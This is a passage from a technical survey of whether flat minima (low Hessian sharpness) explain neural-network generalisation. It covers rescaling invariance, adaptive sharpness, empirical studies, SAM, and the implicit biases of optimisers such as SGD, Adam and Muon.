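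The rescaling does change the Hessian. It divides the first layer's block of second derivatives by a² and multiplies the second layer's by a². The top eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so if the first layer's block has a positive diagonal entry γ, the rescaled network has sharpness of at least γ/a². We can make this bound as large as we like by choosing a small enough a. On the curve of minima xy = 1 from the two-weight example, rescaling with a = 0.1 moves (1, 1), where S is 2, to (0.1, 10), where S is about 100.

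Rescaling causes similar problems for other definitions of flatness. Dinh and colleagues proved that if we measure flatness by the volume of the low-loss region, every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat, because the region extends along all the rescaled copies. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, like the largest one, can grow without limit. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

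The objection also exposes a gap in the sideways-shift argument. Rescaling the weights changes H, but it also rescales the shift Δ between the training and test minima, so ΔᵀHΔ stays the same. We could predict the rise in loss from sharpness only if we knew that shifts had similar lengths in every parametrisation.

But Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, because sharpness is lowest when the layers are balanced. Dinh and colleagues therefore showed that sharp solutions can generalise, but left open whether flat ones can fail to generalise.

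An optimiser is also not equally likely to reach every rescaled copy. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, call the rescaled networks unnatural and think SGD would be unlikely to reach them. The stability threshold rules out the sharpest copies but can still leave a wide range of others.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Another reply is to change the measure of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss when each weight may change only in proportion to its own size. If we double one weight and halve another without changing the network's function, the allowed changes scale with the weights, so adaptive sharpness stays the same. For small changes around a minimum, computing it amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before taking the top eigenvalue. At every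 point on the curve xy = 1, this gives a matrix whose four entries are all 1 and whose top eigenvalue is 2.

Adaptive sharpness is still affected by some irrelevant differences between networks. Scaling up the outputs of a classifier that already gets all its training examples right can lower its adaptive sharpness, because cross-entropy flattens as the predictions become more confident. Some researchers therefore divide the outputs by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness.

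Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention layers depend on the weight matrices W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which stays the same if we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the inverse transpose of A. A measure that corrects for the size of individual weights accounts for this symmetry only when A is diagonal. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) treat all parameter settings related by such symmetries as a single point. They then measure how much the loss rises within a ball on the resulting curved space, where the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path. A first-order approximation of these paths recovers existing adaptive measures. When they include higher-order terms, they report a strong correlation with generalisation for transformers on text and image classification, where earlier studies had found little.

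Removing symmetries makes comparisons of sharpness fairer, but the resulting measure may still not predict test error. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a linear model whose coefficients β are products of two weights each. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness (for random changes to the weights) equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Both are invariant, yet they can rank solutions in opposite orders. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) score 1 on both measures, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 2 on average-case sharpness and 0.5 on worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better if it uses many. The right measure therefore depends on the data, and nobody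 understands image or text data well enough to say which one to use.

### Changing sharpness without changing test accuracy

Kaur and colleagues tested whether ordinary sharpness is related to generalisation by changing one part of the training setup at a time. In most experiments they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10. To test dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, they used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. They stopped every run at 99% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy are also differences in the generalisation gap.

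| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size, in proportion | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Dropout of up to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout of 0.7 instead of 0.1 | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation at a high learning rate | Changes little | Rises |

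Taken alone, the first row supports the hypothesis, but the second shows that the same fall in sharpness, from the same cause, need not bring any gain. There is also no level of sharpness below which flatness starts to help. When small-batch and large-batch runs ended equally sharp, the small-batch runs often had much better test accuracy.

These experiments are evidence against low sharpness being the cause of good generalisation, or at least the only cause. They don't rule out other measures of sharpness, since Kaur and colleagues looked only at the top eigenvalue and computed it on part of the training data. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already reported similar evidence. Larger batches gave a DenseNet larger top eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would predict, but regularised networks generalised better than unregularised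 ones even though their top eigenvalues tended to be larger.

### Comparisons across many models

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness does better on modern networks. They measured the agreement between sharpness and test error with the rank correlation τ, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower.

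- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not identify the best models on ImageNet. On shifted data such as sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%.

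A plausible explanation for the CLIP result is that higher learning rates in fine-tuning gave flatter solutions but also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original data set, which had made it robust. On this account, low sharpness was a sign of a high learning rate, which was harmful here.

Many ImageNet models are far from fitting their training data perfectly, so their sharpness over a small neighbourhood may reflect the slope of the loss more than its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was only 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers,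 it was as low as −0.68.

Two smaller studies suggest where sharpness may still be informative. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning. It finds that overall sharpness does not predict how well the averaged models perform on shifted data, but that the sharpness of individual layers is a better predictor. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds that an upper limit on the top eigenvalue is associated with test performance. About 90% of the solutions in that study had low limits and the rest were outliers, so the association may reflect extreme cases more than typical ones.

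Sharpness is also an unreliable way to choose a checkpoint within a single run. In *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), the ResNet checkpoint with the lowest top eigenvalue came at epoch 1,000 and reached 55.4% accuracy on data from a different source. The checkpoint selected using another Hessian-based criterion came at epoch 300 and reached 56.9%.

### One optimiser or several?

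The clearest recent evidence that flatter solutions generalise better comes from runs that share an optimiser. Čović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at fixed learning rates, with 64 runs each for Muon, SGD and Adam. Within each optimiser, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap was between 0.45 and 0.69. The correlation was weaker for ordinary sharpness, from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD, so ordinary sharpness accounted for between 7% and 24% of the variation in the gap.

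The relationship did not hold across optimisers. Muon's adaptive sharpness averaged 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but its generalisation gap was not smaller to match. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the order reversed, with Muon averaging 0.71, Adam 0.56 and SGD 0.32. Yet a variant of Muon had the best validation accuracy, at 94% against 92% for Adam and SGD. The correlation within each optimiser also disappeared under this schedule, which is the one people would use in practice because it gave every optimiser higher accuracy.

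Sharpness can therefore correlate with generalisation within each optimiser but not across optimisers, just as it did within groups of ResNets but not across them. Even the correlation within an optimiser may not be caused by sharpness. The learning rate influences both the final sharpness and the features that a network learns, so a search over learning rates can produce the correlation by itself. The claim that Muon generalises better than Adam because it finds flatter solutions would need evidence that sharpness predicts the gap when the optimiser changes, and these runs suggest that it doesn't.

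### What flatness guarantees with one input

Flatness provably prevents overfitting in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single number as input, and squared error as the loss. Mulayoff and colleagues proved in 2021 that such networks compute smooth functions at stable minima, assuming they fit the training data perfectly. In 2024 Qiao and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy labels that the network does not fit perfectly.

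Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly, and one of its units has input weight a and output weight w. The network's graph consists of straight pieces, and the unit adds a kink where the slope changes by |aw|. With loss ½(f − y)² averaged over the examples, the Hessian is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output f with respect to the parameters. Its top eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average g, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.

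Suppose a fraction p of the inputs lie on the side of the kink where the unit is active, at an average distance m from the kink and with average value μ. The unit then contributes p²(a²m² + w²(1 + μ²)) to that squared length. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so

S ≥ 1 + 2Σ |aw| p²m√(1 + μ²)

with the sum over all units. The 1 comes from the constant that the network adds to its output. Only the products aw appear on the right, so no rescaling can get around the bound.

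Suppose 100 examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, all labelled −1 except for one near the middle that is wrongly labelled 1. To fit the wrong label, the graph has to rise by 2 and fall again over a distance of 0.04, which requires slope changes of 100, 200 and 100. The factor p²m√(1 + μ²) is about 0.14 there, so S must be at least about 110. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle on a solution that fits the wrong label, however many units the network has.

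The guarantee is weaker near the ends of the data. Few examples lie beyond a kink at an input of 0.9, and the factor there is about 800 times smaller, so a stable network can bend sharply at that point.

### More than one input

With more inputs, many more examples are near an edge of the data. If 1,000 examples lie on a circle and are labelled 1 or −1 by any rule, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. The network can therefore give each example its own unit that is inactive on all the others. Each unit needs an output of 1 or −1 on its example, and if we balance each unit's weights, the sharpness of the whole network is 1 + 2√2/1,000, or about 1.003. No perfect fit can have sharpness below 1, so this network is almost as flat as possible. But it has only memorised its examples, and we can make the units so narrow that it outputs 0 nearly everywhere else.

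Data that fill a ball are less extreme, but the share of a ball's volume in the outer 10% of its radius rises from 10% in one dimension to 65% in ten and 99.997% in a hundred. Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that flatness still implies generalisation for networks of this kind with several inputs, but that the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of inputs grows. For images, which have thousands of inputs, the guarantee is practically useless without further assumptions about the data.

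### Why the loss function matters

The one-input guarantee also fails if we replace squared error with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Each example's weight in the Hessian is then p(1 − p), where p is again the probability given to the correct class. This weight is close to zero when the network is confident, so a network that is confident about every training example can be flat even if its function has abrupt bends.

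Qiao and Wang turned this into a proof. For n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, they construct a network that outputs γ or −γ with the correct sign at every example, and whose sharpness is at most proportional to

(n² γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. As γ grows, the network becomes arbitrarily flat while still fitting every label, and it overfits badly if some of the labels are noise. Under squared error, such a fit would have to be sharp. The rescaling objection left open whether a flat solution can generalise badly, and this example shows that it can.

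Flatness does limit bends where the network is uncertain. The limit loosens quickly as outputs grow, because the weight p(1 − p) falls from 0.20 at an output of 1 to 0.007 at 5. Qiao and Wang also prove that if a solution's expected loss already approaches, however slowly, the best possible as the number of training examples n grows, and its outputs stay bounded, then flatness speeds up this convergence to a nearly optimal rate. The excess loss shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), but only in the part of the input range between uncertain regions, and only if the network fits the data there at least as well as the true function does.

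In the simulations, with 80 to 400 noisy examples and 400 hidden units, gradient descent at a constant step size did not reach the flat overfitting solutions, especially when there were many examples. Large steps gave simpler functions than small steps. But the theorems describe solutions of a given flatness and do not show that gradient descent will find the good ones.

### Does SAM help because it lowers sharpness?

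SAM, which takes its gradient a distance r uphill from the current parameters, was designed to find flat solutions, and it often improves test accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues raised r for a VGG without batch normalisation, trained on batches of 100 images, sharpness fell and test accuracy rose. From these results alone, lower sharpness would be the natural explanation for the higher accuracy.

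With batches of 5,000, raising r still lowered sharpness, but test accuracy no longer improved and sometimes fell slightly. A ResNet without batch normalisation behaved the same way. With batch normalisation added to the VGG, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, though this test used a single random seed. Sharpness fell in all these cases but accuracy rose only in some, so lower sharpness is not sufficient to produce SAM's gains.

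In theory too, flatter solutions do not always generalise better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In the third, some of the flattest solutions again generalise badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something other than sharpness must be guiding them.

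Chang and Khanna propose that the explanation is SAM's preference for curvature shared by many examples. A network that uses common features has curvature shared between units, whereas one that stores each example in its own unit, like the network on the circle, has none. This fits the third situation, although their analysis ignores changes in the length of SAM's gradient.

That changing length may itself matter. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, compared SAM with gradient descent on a linear model whose coefficients are products of weights, trained with logistic loss. In the simplest case there is one example with two features, of sizes 1 and 2, and each coefficient is the square of a weight v. For a version of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount r, the weight on a feature of size μ changes at a rate proportional to

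μ(v − r)

as long as v is positive. With r = 1, a weight that starts at 1.1 grows and one that starts at 0.9 shrinks to zero, whatever the sizes of their features. SAM can therefore end up using only the smaller feature, whereas gradient descent always comes to rely on the larger one. Standard SAM eventually agrees with gradient descent here, but it can rely on the smaller feature for much of training, and Moon and colleagues trace this to its division by the gradient length. Under logistic loss, sharpness goes to zero as the weights grow, whichever feature the model uses, so the final sharpness cannot explain the difference between the two classifiers.

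## What can spectra near a solution not tell about an optimiser?

The eigenvalues of the Hessian and of the Jacobian J show whether an optimiser can settle at a given solution, but not whether training will get there, which of many stable solutions it will reach, or how long it will take. Even when every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1, they don't rule out large swings along the way.

### Stable solutions that differ

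A linear model with weights a and b, trained on one example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 5, has the loss ½(2a + b − 5)². Every point on the line 2a + b = 5 is a minimum, and the Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues 5 and 0. At a given step size, gradient descent is therefore stable at every point on the line or at none. The table shows where three methods end if they start at a = b = 0.01 and take small steps.

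| Method | a | b | Prediction for inputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, with every step in a halved | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| The same, with each step multiplied by the weight's own size | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

All three fit the example exactly, and the Hessian is identical at all three solutions, but they make different predictions on new data.

Gradient descent may also never reach a stable minimum. The loss x²e^(−x) has a minimum at x = 0 with curvature 2, so gradient descent is linearly stable there at any learning rate below 1. But the loss slopes downwards to the right of x = 2, so a run that starts at x = 3 keeps moving away from the minimum.

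*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared a network trained with SGD to one trained with Muon without momentum. Both fitted their training data perfectly. The task had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. Each source and channel had its own layer, and all shared a middle layer. The network had to produce the same four vectors whatever the source, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel during training. The SGD network was also correct on the other 35, while the Muon network generalised poorly to them. The middle layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, which matches the dimension of the task, and a much higher effective rank after Muon. The Jacobian test could not have predicted this difference, because Muon's update has no Jacobian at a minimum.

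Their explanation is the path each optimiser takes during training. In a linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first, and each takes a time inversely proportional to its strength s. Muon learns all components at once and at the same speed, so each takes a time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while Muon takes half as long. Gradient descent can therefore fit the data with a few shared components before others have grown.

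They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips. The training sequences used skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The model trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2.

Which bias helps depends on the data. In another of their experiments, each training image of a handwritten digit also contained a pixel whose position revealed the label. On test images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon when the training pixel had been faint, but less accurate when it had been bright. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a case where the simpler solution is worse. On clusters of synthetic points, gradient descent gave a two-layer ReLU network a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam gave it a curved one that was closer to the best possible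 boundary and more accurate on test data.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimiser helps determine which of them training can reach. The paper therefore suggests designing optimisers to favour particular kinds of solution, even if training is somewhat slower. One proposal multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's size, as in the last row of the table. Small weights then hardly move, so the solution relies on a few large ones.

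They also trained small networks, from the same initial weights, on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. The network trained with Shampoo, whose preconditioner mixes parameters, forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions. This is weaker evidence than the 49-combination task, because training stopped according to test error and the networks were not matched on training loss. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments.

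Sharpness may still be informative about forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM, high learning rates or a shorter final decay of the learning rate, each of which favours flatter minima. These models forgot up to 80% less when later trained on other data. A short SAM phase also reduced forgetting by 31% in an existing model with a billion parameters. All three changes affect more than sharpness, so the results do not isolate flatness as the cause.

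### Drift along a surface of minima

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that when a model has D parameters and n examples with one output each, the surface of perfect fits has dimension D − n if the gradients of the n outputs are linearly independent. Under this condition, a network with a million parameters that fits 5,000 examples perfectly has 995,000 zero eigenvalues in its squared-error Hessian. Each zero eigenvalue gives the Jacobian of gradient descent an eigenvalue of 1, so any drift along the surface must come from higher-order terms.

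Label noise gives a case that one can work out. At each step, add a fresh random error with mean zero and standard deviation δ to the target. Even at a perfect fit, the gradient of a single step is then not zero, although its average is. The drift follows in three steps:

1. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the gradient noise has variance δ²λ. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²δ²λ. For a small learning rate η, the variance of the displacement settles at ηδ²/2, whatever the value of λ.
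2. A displacement x changes the gradient by ½x²∇λ, the same third-order term that keeps sharpness near 2/η in full-batch training. On average this is ¼ηδ²∇λ.
3. Adding up all the curved directions and multiplying by −η gives the drift per step, of which only the part along the surface matters:

−(η²δ²/4)∇Tr(H)

SGD with label noise therefore moves along the surface towards a smaller trace of the Hessian. The number of steps it needs to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η². Li, Wang and Arora prove that the formula holds over that many steps in the limit of small η.

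The two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)² shows that this drift can be slow but large. Each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²e², with or without label noise, where e is the error on the current target. On the curve xy = 1, e² is zero without label noise and averages δ² with it. At η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, x² − y² halves about every 28,000 steps. In a run that starts at the minimum x = 4, y = 0.25, the sharpness falls from 16 to below 2.5 in 100,000 steps. The stability threshold is 200 throughout, so instability does not cause this fall.

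Ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes when a network fits its training data perfectly, so it does not produce this drift. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tests label noise on networks that classify all their training data correctly but generalise poorly, one with 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at these solutions, but SGD with 20% of the labels flipped at random moved to flatter ones that did much better on test data.

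The direction of the drift also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that under label noise Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace. For example, the minima of the loss ½(u² + v² − 1)² form a circle, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at every point of it. The sharpness and the trace are therefore both 4 everywhere on the circle, and SGD with label noise, which reduces the trace, has no preferred point. The diagonal entries are 4u² and 4v², so Adam reduces 2|u| + 2|v|. This sum is 2.83 where the two weights are equal and 2 where one of them is zero, so Adam drifts towards solutions that use a single weight, even though the eigenvalues stay the same.

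This bias helped in a regression problem with 10,000 features, only 50 of which mattered. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. The bias hurt when the task was to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Adam and SGD reached similar training errors there. Adam's solution had a lower value of Adam's own measure, but a larger trace and a higher test error.

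The theory assumes small learning rates and a preconditioner that changes very slowly. Adam's bias can differ over shorter stretches of training. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) finds that with large batches, Adam's memory of past gradients tends to push it towards sharper regions, and more strongly when β₂ is larger. With small batches, the effect of β₂ reverses, so a larger β₂ can counteract the push. The paper's experiments with language models support this reversal qualitatively.

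### Losses without a minimum

Under cross-entropy, there may be no solution to linearise at. With one weight w and one example, the loss can be log(1 + e^(−w)). Its slope is negative everywhere, so the update has no fixed point and gradient descent increases w forever. With η = 1 and w starting at 0, w is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The curvature shrinks towards zero along with the loss. A penalty on the squared weight would create a finite minimum.

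With several weights, the direction in which they grow determines the classifier. Suppose the single example has features 2 and 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while sign descent keeps them equal. On a new example with features 1 and −1.5, the first classifier gives a positive score and the second a negative one. In both cases the loss and all the Hessian eigenvalues go to zero, so the limiting spectra are identical even though the classifiers disagree. Li, Wen and Lyu cite earlier results in which the weights under gradient descent approach the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin.

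### Growth before decay

The spectral radius ρ(J) describes only the long run. For heavy-ball momentum on a one-parameter quadratic with curvature λ, successive displacements satisfy

xₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₖ − βxₖ₋₁

At β = 0.9 and ηλ = (1 − √β)² ≈ 0.0026, the two eigenvalues of J coincide at √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so displacements must eventually shrink by about 5% per step. Suppose x₋₁ = 0 and x₀ = 1, so the parameter has just moved one unit away from the minimum. The exact solution is

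xₖ = (k + 1)(0.949)ᵏ

| Step | Decay at the rate ρ(J) | Actual displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 0.39 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| 85 | 0.011 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

The displacement grows more than sevenfold and takes 85 steps to fall below its starting value. This growth comes from the initial momentum, and a run that starts at rest at this curvature doesn't grow. But the eigenvalues also coincide at ηλ ≈ 3.797, just below the stability threshold of 3.8. There, an oscillation that starts at rest grows to 14 times its initial size around step 18, which raises the loss almost 200-fold. It then dies out if the quadratic approximation still holds at that size.

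Such growth is possible because J is not a normal matrix. A real matrix is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, which means that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The size of a displacement can then never exceed ρ(J)ᵗ times its initial size after t steps. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix can be almost parallel. A small displacement may then consist of two large components that nearly cancel, and it grows if the cancellation fails before the components have shrunk. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors, and cond(V) the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The bound becomes

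‖Jᵗd‖ ≤ cond(V) ρ(J)ᵗ‖d‖

For perpendicular unit eigenvectors cond(V) is 1, and it becomes infinite when two eigenvectors merge, as they do in the heavy-ball example.

In *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, Ghosh (2026) proposes cond(V) as a warning signal. The Jacobian of gradient descent, I − ηH, is symmetric and therefore normal. With a frozen preconditioner P, the Jacobian is normal only if PH = HP, which rarely holds for Adam. Momentum also makes the Jacobian non-normal, except in special settings.

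Ghosh tested the signal on a network with 241 parameters that learned a noisy linear function of ten inputs. With momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.18, the loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95 and then settled. cond(V) was mostly between 50 and 500 during the spikes and mostly between 10 and 30 afterwards. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout. A second run, with momentum of 0.95, showed a similar separation.

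The evidence for an early warning is weak, however. Since ρ(J) never fell below 1, the experiment did not show growth in an update that is stable according to its eigenvalues. A spectral radius of 1.04 sustained for 80 steps could by itself amplify a displacement 23-fold. The signal gave no warning of the first two spikes. Ghosh reports that sharpness crossed its threshold earlier, but used a threshold of 11.1, which is 2/η. Heavy ball's threshold is 21.1 at these settings, so Ghosh may overstate how much earlier the crossing occurred.

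Ghosh repeated the experiment with five random seeds, starting each run with 100 steps at a low learning rate, and the sharp spikes did not occur. The average cond(V) was still between 30 and 100, which overlaps with its range during the earlier spikes. Adam showed no consistent signal. The spectral radius calculated with a frozen preconditioner rose to about 33 even though training converged normally. The preconditioner was changing too fast for that calculation to be reliable.

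The value of cond(V) also depends on the units of the memory. In Ghosh's one-parameter example, with a curvature of 5 and the same optimiser settings as in the first run, the state can grow fivefold in one step, mostly because a displacement of 1 adds a gradient of 5 to the memory. If we multiply the memory by η, so that it is recorded as the step it causes, the largest growth in one step is a factor of 1.4, and cond(V) falls from about 6.2 to 1.6. We would therefore have to fix the units before comparing optimisers by cond(V).

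### The cost of the whole path

Even if two optimisers have the same spectral radius, one can train much faster. Suppose a quadratic has ten directions that contribute equally to the initial loss. One method shrinks the displacement by 1% per step in every direction. Another shrinks it by 1% in one direction and by 50% in the other nine. Both have a spectral radius of 0.99, but the loss summed over all steps is about eight times as large for the first method.

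Hong, in *Spectral Equalization Minimizes Total Training Energy*, uses this sum to explain why optimisers with similar final rates behave differently early on. Hong treats the optimiser as a controller that receives the gradient as feedback, and the sum as the energy it must remove. If a direction has curvature λ and initial displacement a, and each step multiplies the displacement by q, it contributes in proportion to

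λa²/(1 − q²)

Each direction's contribution to the total rises more and more steeply as q approaches 1, so a few slow directions can dominate. For a given weighted average of q, the total is smallest when all directions shrink at the same rate. Hong argues that Muon comes closer to equal rates because it makes all singular values of its update equal.

In three MNIST networks, Muon spread the energy more evenly across directions than SGD or AdamW did in every hidden layer that Hong monitored, but it gave the lowest total energy in only two of the networks. This is consistent with the theory, because equal rates are best only among methods with the same average rate. In the ten-direction example, the method with equal rates is slower. The formula also assumes that each displacement shrinks by a constant factor at each step, whereas Muon with a fixed learning rate moves a fixed distance.

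In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured progress within individual steps. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters and tuned the learning rate for each optimiser. Because Muon reaches a given loss sooner, they compared Muon and Adam at equal validation loss instead of at equal step numbers. They split the fall in loss from a step d into the fall that the gradient predicts, −g·d, and a curvature term, ½dᵀHd, which is subtracted from it.

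The gradient term predicted similar falls in loss for Adam and Muon, and their steps had similar lengths. But the curvature along the step, dᵀHd/‖d‖², was on average 1.76 times as large for Adam as for Muon, so it cancelled more of Adam's predicted fall. Wang and colleagues measured this curvature on the current batch at the current weights, whereas the κ in the exact descent formula averages it between two iterates. For Muon, the loss fell slightly more than the gradient and curvature terms predicted, so higher-order terms may add to its advantage.

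A small quadratic example shows how the direction of a step can matter this much. The weights form a 10 × 10 diagonal matrix. The loss has curvature 100 along the first diagonal entry and 1 along each of the other nine, and the gradient is 5 in the first entry and 1 in each of the others. The table gives the curvature along each method's step and the fall in loss at the best step length.

| Method | Curvature along the step | Largest fall in loss |
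|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 73.8 | 0.23 |
| Muon without momentum | 10.9 | 0.90 |

Gradient descent moves mostly in the steepest direction, while Muon moves equally in all ten directions. Both have the same Hessian and starting point, so the fourfold difference in progress comes only from the direction of the step. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for quadratics where the gradient is larger in the steep directions.

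They also trained a smaller model on artificial text in which they could vary how unevenly words occurred. Relative to Muon's value on the most even text, the curvature along Adam's steps rose from 1.63 to 2.38 as the text became more uneven, while the curvature along Muon's steps rose only from 1.00 to 1.25. The difference between Adam and Muon therefore depends partly on the data.

The ratio of 1.76 may reflect differences in the weights as well as in update direction. Each optimiser's curvature was measured at the weights it had reached, and Muon may have reached a flatter region. Computing both updates at the same weights would separate the two effects.

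The faster optimiser does not always give the better model. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), methods based on Muon gave the lowest validation perplexity on two small language models. On CIFAR-10 they reached the lowest training loss, but methods based on AdamW had the highest final accuracy.

### Checks for a fair comparison

Several checks can prevent an artefact of the setup from looking like a difference between optimisers:

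- Search for the best learning rate separately for each optimiser, and convert it to an effective learning rate before comparing thresholds. Compare solutions at equal training loss, since a faster optimiser will be further along at any given step.
- Report the batch size, momentum and β₂, since their effects on sharpness depend on one another.
- To test stability, use the measure that fits the update, such as preconditioned sharpness for Adam or generalised sharpness for Muon. To ask which solution is flatter, apply one common measure to all of them, preferably one that ignores rescaling of the weights. For sign descent and Muon, report the curvature itself as well as its ratio to the gradient size.
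- Measure throughout the run, since a final value does not show earlier spikes and, under cross-entropy, comes after the late fall in sharpness.
- Test the models on inputs that can tell solutions apart, such as the 35 unseen combinations of source and channel.
- Repeat each setting with several random seeds. If test accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, so a gap of half a point means little. With five seeds per optimiser, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.19.
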